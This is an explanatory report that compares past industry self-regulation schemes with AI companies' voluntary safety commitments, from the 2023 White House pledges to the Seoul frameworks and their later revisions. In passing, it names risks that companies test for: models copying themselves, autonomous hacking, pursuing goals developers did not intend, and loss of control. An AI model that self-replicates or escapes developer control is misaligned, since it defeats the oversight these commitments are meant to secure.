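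Food companies had fallen far short of their target, yet the government did not propose to tax them. It said that using taxes to change recipes across the food industry would be difficult in practice, and instead planned to make large food businesses report on how healthy their sales were. Missing the target therefore cost companies little, as a food company might have guessed in 2016.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

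In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public made little distinction between chemical companies, and favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Nash observed that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that people see as unsafe, untrustworthy or unable to control themselves. The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched such a code, Responsible Care, in 1989 and required all its members to take part. Basta wrote in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing* that some people saw the code as a defensive move "to head off an avalanche of regulation".

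The programme recommended more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets, assessed its own progress once a year and sent the results to the association. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but had never done so. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because competition law often restricts how far competitors can punish one another.

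In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the reports of toxic releases that American factories must file with the EPA, covering 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a factory of a given size and type would normally release in a given year. A factory's score was the difference between its actual and expected releases.

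Companies that polluted heavily for their size and line of business were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. Members also improved their scores more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time. This comparison could detect an effect only in companies that joined or left after 1990, and most members had belonged from the start. King and Lenox therefore advised caution about concluding that membership had slowed improvement, but were more confident that it had not sped it up.

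Over the same ten years, the industry's toxic releases, weighted by how poisonous they were, fell by nearly half. Non-members improved at least as fast as members, but an association that looked only at its members' emissions could easily have concluded that its programme was working.

Later research is more mixed. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) found that members' plants polluted more than comparable plants outside the programme. A companion paper found that members had fewer industrial accidents. The results may differ because accidents make the news and damage the whole industry's reputation, while slightly higher routine emissions rarely do.

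The industry did tighten the programme. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it responded to the criticism by saying that it had replaced the old codes with a management system and added a mandatory security programme, with outside verification. Certification by outside auditors followed, so companies no longer simply graded themselves. But the auditors certify that a company has procedures and follows them. A company can do that while setting itself easy targets, so the change in design is not evidence that pollution fell faster.

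### Peer inspection of nuclear plants

The companies that run American nuclear plants set up a much stricter system. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down that March, and every operator joined.

INPO sends teams to inspect each plant about every two years. The teams include experienced staff from other companies' plants. INPO grades the plant and reports privately to its management, and chief executives learn how their plants compare with others. A poor grade can also raise insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer has taken INPO's assessments into account in setting them.

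Operators that ignored their peers in INPO knew that it might report them to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. King and Lenox reported that by 2000 INPO had twice shared its assessment of a plant with the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one of these cases. They quoted the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

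Operators also had an unusually strong interest in one another's safety. Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. Three Mile Island had damaged the prospects of companies that had nothing to do with it, and another accident could have turned the NRC or the public against every reactor in the country. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owners of all the other reactors must also contribute if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own liability insurance covers.

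Safety improved greatly. Around 1980 a typical American reactor had several unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the end of the 1990s it had fewer than one. Rees judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. But it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and there were no non-members to compare with. Peer inspection also had failures. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had gone on for years without INPO or the NRC stopping it.

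### Selection bias and the wider record

Comparing members with non-members can mislead, because companies choose whether to join. Suppose 40 of 100 factories have already ordered equipment that will cut their emissions by 30%, and the other 60 will cut theirs by 10%. A voluntary scheme then opens, with no requirements beyond what the 40 already plan to do. They join because membership costs them nothing and brings good publicity. A few years later, members have cut emissions by three times as much as non-members, though the scheme caused none of the difference. This problem is called *selection bias*, because the companies that joined already differed from the rest in ways that affected the result.

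A useful scheme can also look ineffective if the companies that join it are slow to improve. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discussed *adverse selection*, in which poor performers have the most reason to join because membership makes them look like everyone else. Adverse selection is one reason to be careful with the Responsible Care results, although King and Lenox accounted for how dirty each company was at the start.

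The long dispute over the EPA's 33/50 programme is partly about which companies chose to join. In 1991 the agency began asking companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. They reached the 50% goal a year early. However, the EPA measured the cuts from 1988, so reductions that companies had made before the programme existed counted towards the goal. Two of the chemicals damaged the ozone layer, and countries were already phasing them out under an international treaty.

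Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical companies and estimated that the programme reduced releases, after accounting for the fact that participants had chosen to join. But Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?*, concluded that the programme had not caused the participants' reductions, although its target was met.

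Broader reviews encountered the same problem. *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, 2003) found that most of the schemes it considered had met their targets, but few had clearly improved on what would have happened without them. *Reality Check* (Morgenstern and Pizer, 2007) collected studies of seven programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan. Most seemed to have some effect, but none produced dramatic improvements.

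The European carmakers, by contrast, broke a promise that would have required real change, but they may still have done more for the environment than companies that kept easy promises. Judging a commitment requires knowing what the company would have done without it, as well as whether the company kept it.

### Applying the cases to AI

The Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* reports King's later view that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or a threat of regulation, and on impartial checks of compliance. The four cases broadly support him, but the carmakers had both and still failed. They lacked a consequence for each company that would arrive soon enough to matter. Drinks makers faced the levy, which each company would have to pay on its own products from a known date, and a nuclear operator could face a bad grade, a higher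 premium or a shutdown.

Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies. Only six signed the White House Accord, so each can easily see what the others are doing, and a peer inspection system would be small enough to run. But American nuclear operators were mostly utilities that did not compete for customers, so they lost little by showing each other how they ran their plants. An AI developer that let a rival's engineers inspect its unreleased models could lose its lead. Using external evaluators would partly avoid this problem, if the companies gave them enough access.

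AI companies may also share less of the damage from an accident. They have no common liability fund like the nuclear operators', and if one developer had a disaster, its customers might switch to the others. AI companies would have more reason to police each other if they expected the government to respond to any serious accident with strict rules for all of them. A president who says no such rules are coming gives them less reason to do so.

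The speed of AI development is another difficulty. The carmakers' agreement had an interim check after five years and a deadline after ten. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so under the same schedule a company could break a promise and release several generations of models before anyone responded. Even the two years' notice that worked well for the soft drinks levy would be long for AI.

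The hardest problem is measurement. Officials could measure the sugar in a drink, and even the flawed car tests gave a number that anyone could compare with the target of 140. There is no comparable measure of the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon or will break into a computer system on its own. A year without a serious incident might mean that a company's safeguards work, that nobody noticed a failure or that the company was lucky. AI commitments therefore tend to resemble Responsible Care, in that companies promise to run tests, publish policies and set up committees.

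## The 2023 White House commitments and how well they were kept

The commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 contained no numerical targets and no deadlines. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight promises. The companies would:

1. test models by *red-teaming* (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), with help from outside experts, for risks such as weapons development, hacking, self-replication and discrimination;
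2. share information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased *model weights*, the learned numbers that anyone needs to run a model, from hackers and disloyal staff;
4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
5. develop watermarks or other ways to show that AI made a recording or an image;
6. publish a report on every significant new model, covering its abilities, limitations and safety tests;
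7. give priority to research on social risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Some of these promises were much harder to keep than others. Companies were already promoting AI as useful in medicine and climate research, so the eighth promise required little of them. Outside testing and protection against spies cost money and can delay a release.

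The July text also had a narrow scope. Promises that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4. A company could therefore release a new model about as capable as GPT-4 without red-teaming it and not break its commitment. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version for companies that signed in September, instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. This suited companies like Salesforce better, since they were not trying to build the most capable model.

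### Signatories and the prospect of regulation

Seven companies signed the commitments on 21 July 2023. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Biden administration described the commitments as only a first step towards binding obligations, and was also preparing an executive order and legislation. But lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine warned that binding requirements would take time.

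Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI also made the commitments on 12 September. The White House now called the commitments a "bridge to government action", and the executive order came seven weeks later. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had just published a plan to license developers of the most advanced models.

Apple signed the commitments in July 2024, while preparing to release its Apple Intelligence features, according to Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant* (2024). By then the executive order had been in force for nine months, and federal agencies had reported finishing every task due so far, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). Congress had passed no general law on frontier models, and the Republican Party had promised in its platform to repeal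 the order.

The first 15 companies therefore faced a mixed threat. An executive order was nearly certain but could use only the powers Congress had already granted, and a new statute was much less likely. The terms they accepted seem to reflect this threat, since they included some costly measures but were worded loosely enough that each company could decide how much to do.

### How researchers scored the companies

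The White House set up no system to monitor the commitments. The most thorough outside check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), in which four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford scored all 16 signatories.

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company uses outside experts for red-teaming. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed that it met the indicator. They used evidence up to 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship, such as o1 for OpenAI and Llama 3.3 for Meta.

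Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each point. They agreed on 363 of them, or 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Their agreement rate was well above the roughly 50% expected from random scoring, given that companies earned about half of the points, but many decisions were close.

| Company | Signed | Score (%) |
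|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83 |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80 |
| Google | July 2023 | 77 |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73 |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 67 |
| Meta | July 2023 | 67 |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53 |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 50 |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | 50 |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43 |
| Adobe | September 2023 | 37 |
| Inflection AI | July 2023 | 37 |
| Palantir | September 2023 | 37 |
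| Scale AI | September 2023 | 37 |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | 37 |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13 |

These scores come from the version of the paper published in the proceedings of the 2025 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Its results section gives the 53.3% average used here, but its abstract gives 54%, and the abstracts of other versions give 52% or 53%. Part of the variation comes from Palantir's score, which is 47% in a longer version that Wang and colleagues released. There, they gave Palantir full marks for protecting model weights on the grounds that it does not develop frontier models.

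### Scores by commitment

The longer version also breaks the scores down by commitment.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | 4 | 92 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64 |
| Research on social risks | 4 | 55 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53 |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35 |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35 |
| Rewards for reporting weaknesses | 2 | 34 |
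| Model-weight security | 3 | 17 |

The headline average for model-weight security is 17% in every version. This counts Palantir among 11 companies with no points; with Palantir's default marks, the average would be 23%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two points out of three. Anthropic was the only company to say publicly that it had a programme for detecting insider threats.

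The high score for watermarking is misleading because half of the companies had no flagship model that produced sound or images, and the researchers automatically gave each of them all four points. Those points make up more than a third of the total for a company like Inflection, which scored 37%. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged about 84%, so most of them had done real work on this promise.

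The companies' average score of 34% for rewarding people who report weaknesses may be too low. Companies promised either to set up a bounty or prize for people who find flaws in their AI or to add AI to an existing bounty programme. The researchers made these two separate indicators, so a company that did only one scored 50%. Google, Meta, Amazon, Adobe and Inflection each lost a point this way. If either step is enough, eight companies kept the promise and the average rises to 50%.

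The total also gives every indicator equal weight. A company gets one point for listing the proper uses of its model and one for red-teaming it against all the risks named in the commitments. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which they would have done anyway to attract customers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every named risk. They were also the only ones to show that they had shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, access to their models.

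### How wording affects the verdict

The seventh commitment is especially vague. Companies promised "generally" to advance privacy, protect children and empower their trust and safety teams, with no indication of how much would be enough. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also did things that undermined them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, two organisations that fight child abuse. Yet the researchers noted that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The commitment's wording is too vague to establish whether Meta kept the promise.

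The sixth commitment is easier to judge. Companies promised to publish reports on significant new models that included the results of adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model fail. Google's technical report on Gemini described three kinds of external testing but not the results, so Google got no point. Amazon and Meta also described their methods without the results. Only Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI published results.

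Anyone can check that judgement by looking for the results in the report. Under the commitment's wording, the company decides which releases are significant and may withhold findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. But a company that publishes no results at all for a major new model within the commitment's scope has not done what it promised.

The scope of the July text makes even the reporting promise harder to apply. The researchers judged Microsoft on Phi-4, a small model that was not the most powerful in the industry when it came out. Microsoft could argue that the text did not require a report on Phi-4, so a company that missed a point did not necessarily break a promise.

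Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show it had been met. Companies have a reason to resist this, since precise wording makes failure obvious.

### Early and late signatories

The July 2023 signatories scored 69.0% on average, and the September group scored 44.6%. The researchers suspected that the first group's businesses suited the commitments better. The gap is not good evidence that signing two months earlier made companies behave better, since both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring ended.

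The companies' scores divide more clearly by membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The six members averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. All six had signed the commitments in July. Inflection, the only other July signatory, scored 37%, below the September average.

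Membership may not have caused the difference either. The forum's members were mostly large companies building frontier models that had safety staff and regularly published technical reports. Membership also earned points directly, because the researchers accepted it as evidence for two of the information-sharing indicators, but those two points account for less than seven percentage points of the gap, which is about 34.

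Apple is also a poor test of how signing late affects a company's score, because it had only five months between signing and the end of the scoring period, and no other company signed in 2024.

Comparing early and late signatories has the same selection problem as the 33/50 programme, because the White House approached the leading developers first. Wang and colleagues did not compare companies' conduct before and after signing, but they urged companies to publish reports showing what they had changed because of their promises.

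### Disclosure and conduct

The study's main limitation is that it measures what companies disclose. A company with excellent protection for its model weights gets no points if it keeps the details private, which may be sensible because publishing them could help a thief. The low score for weight security might mean either that companies neglected a costly promise that outsiders could not check, or that they protected their weights well and said nothing.

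The researchers accepted that companies might have done more than they disclosed, but argued that one purpose of the commitments was to earn public trust, which people cannot base on conduct they know nothing about. They also argued that companies could reveal more without harm. At least one company had met each of the three indicators on weight security, so the others could presumably have disclosed as much.

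This is a good defence of scoring companies on openness, but it does not show that a company with a low score was careless. The researchers also conceded that the sixth commitment was the only one in which companies promised to publish information. That concession went too far, because companies also promised under the first commitment to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures publicly. A company that did not disclose its red-teaming broke part of its promise, even if its testing was thorough.

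Public documents can also make a company look better than it is. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signing, cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week. A whistleblower told the Post that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. Wang and colleagues deliberately excluded such reports, and they scored a later model.

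The two accounts conflict over OpenAI's rewards for people who find flaws. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points for the programme, based on a 2023 OpenAI document.

Stein-Perlman thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, often with weak measures. That sounds more generous than an average of 53%, but it is harsher on the commitments, because it means companies could comply without doing much. He and Wang's team agreed on some failures. Neither found evidence that Microsoft or Meta tested whether their models could copy themselves, a risk listed in the first commitment. Meta told Transformer that it did not test for this specifically but did test for autonomous hacking, which could be an early sign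 of the same ability.

### The executive order and its revocation

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which turned parts of two promises into legal duties. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information. The order covered companies that were developing, or intended to develop, models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which was more than any model known at the time. They had to tell the government about:

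- their training plans and how they protected the training process;
- who held the model weights and how they were protected;
- the results of red-team tests.

The last two overlap with the commitments on weight security and red-teaming. The order only required companies to report. It did not require them to meet any particular security standard or bar them from releasing a model that had done badly in tests. The other promises, including rewards for outside researchers and public reports on new models, stayed voluntary.

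Even so, by reporting to officials, a company could explain its defences in confidence without revealing them to thieves, which it could not do through public promises. Officials could also compare one company with another. Such reports would not have raised a company's score in the study, which counted only public evidence.

The Commerce Department proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but had not adopted it when Biden left office. Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back as president, which ended its reporting duties. He could do this without the vote in Congress that repealing a statute would have required.

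Wang and colleagues pointed out that revoking the order did not undo the voluntary commitments, and most of the leading developers had by then made further promises at the Seoul summit of May 2024. But companies could again decide what to tell the government about their tests and security. The study's evidence stops 20 days before the revocation, so it cannot show whether companies neglected the more demanding promises afterwards.

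## Company safety frameworks since the 2024 Seoul summit

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised the British and South Korean governments that each would publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The earlier White House commitments had no deadlines. Most of the leading American developers signed in Seoul, as did Mistral of France, Zhipu of China, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

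### What the companies promised

The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of a database of AI policy documents. Each company would:

- set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, and explain how it had chosen them;
- check its models against those thresholds before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training;
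- describe the safeguards that would keep risks below the thresholds;
- "in the extreme", not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards could do so;
- tell the public how it was doing all this, unless disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.

The promise not to develop or deploy a dangerous model was stronger than anything in the White House text. But each company would choose its own thresholds and judge its own safeguards. The promise was also easy to make, because a company would have to give up a great deal only if one of its later models became dangerous. Companies could also let their approaches "evolve", provided that they told the public and gave reasons.

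Binding rules were closer in some places than in others. The European Union gave its AI Act final approval on the day of the announcement. When asked about mandatory commitments, British officials said that the agreements "speak for themselves", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

### Who published a framework

In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* counted four companies with a safety framework, including three of the 16 signatories to the Seoul commitments. By the Paris summit, 11 companies had one, although xAI's was a draft. Four more companies had also joined the commitments by then, bringing the total to 20.

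The table combines two lists by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows the situation in early 2025, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) shows the situation in December 2025.

| Outcome by December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework by the Paris summit | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
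| Draft by the summit, final version in August 2025 | xAI |
| Framework after the summit | Nvidia |
| Related document, but no framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

At least two of the last group were still behind in June 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, urged Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) to publish full frameworks.

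The deadline seems to have influenced the companies that published frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted that over half of the frameworks had appeared in 2025, and many came out within days of the summit. Some companies may have been preparing for European rules anyway. But eight of the 20 signatories published nothing and suffered no penalty beyond bad publicity.

Some of the published frameworks also lacked promised content. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six frameworks had all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By that count, fewer than a third of the signatories had written down the central promise they made in Seoul. Just after the summit, the Midas Project (2025),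 a watchdog group, had similarly found that most of the original signatories, including Meta, had not met every part of the promise.

### How a framework works

A framework is a set of if-then rules. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain protections in place before going further. One example is the weapons rule in the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

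The rule begins with a *capability threshold*. In the text METR quotes, a model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic then has to find out whether a model can do this. It cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so it relies on substitutes. In an *uplift trial*, some novices plan a task with the model's help and others plan it without, and experts compare the results. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, Anthropic ran such trials, measured how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and used a public benchmark of laboratory knowledge.

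If the tests suggest that the model may have crossed the threshold, Anthropic has to apply stronger safeguards. Tech Policy Press' *How to say no to the next AI release* lists these safeguards as protection against theft of the model weights and against universal *jailbreaks*, prompts that reliably get a model to answer questions it should refuse. Anthropic applied them when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but could not rule it out.

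The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. This is some of the better evidence that frameworks affect what companies do, since the safeguards took work to build and can block legitimate questions from biologists. But the companies could still release their models, so these cases do not show what a company would do if its framework required it to withhold one.

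OpenAI's framework has two capability levels. Models that reach "High" need adequate safeguards before deployment, and models that reach "Critical" also need them during development. Google DeepMind adds an alert below its main threshold to give itself time to prepare.

All of these rules depend heavily on judgement. Suppose an uplift trial finds that 10% of novices produce a workable plan without the model and 25% with it. One company might call that significant help and another might not, and neither would have broken its framework. A company could leave less to judgement by stating in advance how likely and how severe a harm it is willing to accept, but none has done so in much detail.

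### How independent reviewers rated the frameworks

That last finding comes from Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the non-profit SaferAI. They scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance (who decides and who checks). Each score ran from 0%, for a practice the company did not mention, to 100%. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers assigned the initial scores and two others reviewed them. SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 scores.

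The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Most companies had no senior executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. Every company scored 10% or less on looking for previously unidentified kinds of danger.

These scores are very low, but the researchers took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. A better benchmark is what AI companies have already written down. A company that adopted the best written practice among the twelve for each criterion would score 54%. This weakens the excuse that nobody knows how to do better, though it does not show that any one company could easily adopt all of those practices at once.

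The study has two conflicts of interest, one of which it discloses. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. The criteria also build on an earlier paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is one of the study's researchers. The scores measure only what a company has written, so a company that ignores its own good framework would still score well.

The Future of Life Institute assesses companies' conduct as well as their frameworks. For its July 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The indicators covered frameworks, testing, present harms, governance and openness. The table shows the five companies that both organisations rated.

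| Company | SaferAI, framework (2025) | Future of Life Institute, framework (2026) | Future of Life Institute, overall (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The two organisations agree on the leaders but disagree on Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues explained that Meta had made more explicit promises about risk modelling and monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind used looser wording. Ratings that also count safety research and reports on models tend to favour Google DeepMind.

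The index is harder to check than the SaferAI study, because the experts chose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey and received the four lowest overall scores. Answering the survey is one of the indicators, and the reviewers had less information about companies that did not respond. Mistral complained to Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their model weights and leave safety controls to the customer.

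None of this makes the index worthless. It is the most recent comparison, and its low grades for xAI match other evidence.

### Late and missing reports

A framework is of little use to outsiders if they cannot see the test results. Developers usually publish these in a *model card* or *system card*, a report that accompanies a new model. In 2025 three of the Seoul signatories released major models without one.

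Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card until mid-April. It explained the delay by saying the March release was experimental, but within days anyone could use the model for free. Tech Policy Press reported that Google's safety results, when published, showed the model had improved enough at helping with cyberattacks to trigger the company's early-warning alert.

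In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them. The wording of the commitments does not settle the dispute, because the companies promised to be open about their testing but did not say they would report before release. Still, a report published three weeks after a model's public release comes too late to help anyone judge beforehand whether the company should release it.

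xAI's record is worse. It had published only a draft framework by the Paris summit, and said it would finish it within three months. It missed that deadline in May without explanation and published the final version in August. In between, it released Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results, as Stelling and colleagues noted. Dan Hendrycks, an xAI adviser, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but it had not published the results.

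The draft also contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version. Stelling and colleagues reported that Grok 4, released a month before the final version, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. Anyone who read the draft in February had good reason to expect a different response when a model reached that level, although xAI could say that the draft was never binding.

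OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model and so did not need one. Exempting minor updates is reasonable if outsiders can tell where the frontier is, but OpenAI decided that itself, just as Google decided which of its releases were experimental. A reporting commitment is weak if a company can avoid it by relabeling a product.

### Rewriting the promise

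A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. Stelling and colleagues found that several revisions weakened commitments or made them vaguer without clear justification, even though the Seoul signatories had promised to explain such changes. OpenAI and Anthropic explained their changes, and both cited their competitors.

| Company | Earlier policy | Revised policy |
|---|---|---|
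| OpenAI | December 2023: it would not deploy a model whose risk was still "high" after safeguards | April 2025: it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic | September 2023: it would pause training if its models outran its safety measures | February 2026: it no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over competitors |

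OpenAI said that before lowering a requirement under its new clause, it would confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said that it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions matter, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them. Being more protective than the rival is also a weak standard if the rival has hardly any safeguards.

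Anthropic's change attracted more attention because the pause had been the best-known part of its policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the earlier commitment as covering both development and deployment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls that commitment a "binary trigger" and its replacement more flexible.

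Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts more weight on disclosure. It provides for regular reports on risk, a public plan for improving safety and reviews by outside experts. It also separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what it will do alone, and an appendix covers commitments that depend on competitors.

Anthropic mainly argued that pausing alone could backfire. If one company stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", it wrote in the announcement quoted in Shapero's *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026). Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

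*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by someone at Anthropic, added that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the post conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself.

Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. He asked why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic couldn't keep it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained of moving goalposts, and the institute urged Anthropic to restore the pledge. The reviewers still gave Anthropic's framework the best grade of the nine.

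Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is plausible but incomplete. If rivals ignored the pause, Anthropic would lose influence and the ability to study the most capable models, and other companies would build the dangerous models anyway. But by continuing, Anthropic adds to the competitive pressure on those companies. The argument holds only if the good Anthropic does at the frontier outweighs that pressure, and Anthropic is not well placed to judge this impartially.

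Any company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can use the same reasoning. If they all do, each will wait for the others, and the least careful developer will set the standard for the rest. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid this result. Stelling and colleagues warned about it when they found that several companies measured risk relative to competitors.

It is harder to say whether the revision broke the Seoul commitments. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model that cannot be made safe, with no exception for the behaviour of rivals. But they also said that their approaches might evolve, and Anthropic gave its reasons in public, as they had agreed to do. A defender could say that Anthropic followed the procedure for changing its approach, while a critic could answer that a procedure for updating methods should not allow a company to defeat the agreement's purpose.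 The text supports both readings, which is a serious flaw.

### Competition and the parts that became stricter

The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, bringing to four the number of leading companies that have retreated from this kind of promise. Competition is the obvious explanation. It is also the one the companies prefer, and it makes them look less responsible for the result.

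But competition alone would not explain why the same three companies, still competing as before, made other parts of their frameworks stricter. Google DeepMind added rules on manipulation, on models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and on models used only inside the company. Meta described its risks in more detail and added provisions on loss of control, rising from sixth place to fourth in the index. Anthropic promised outside reviews.

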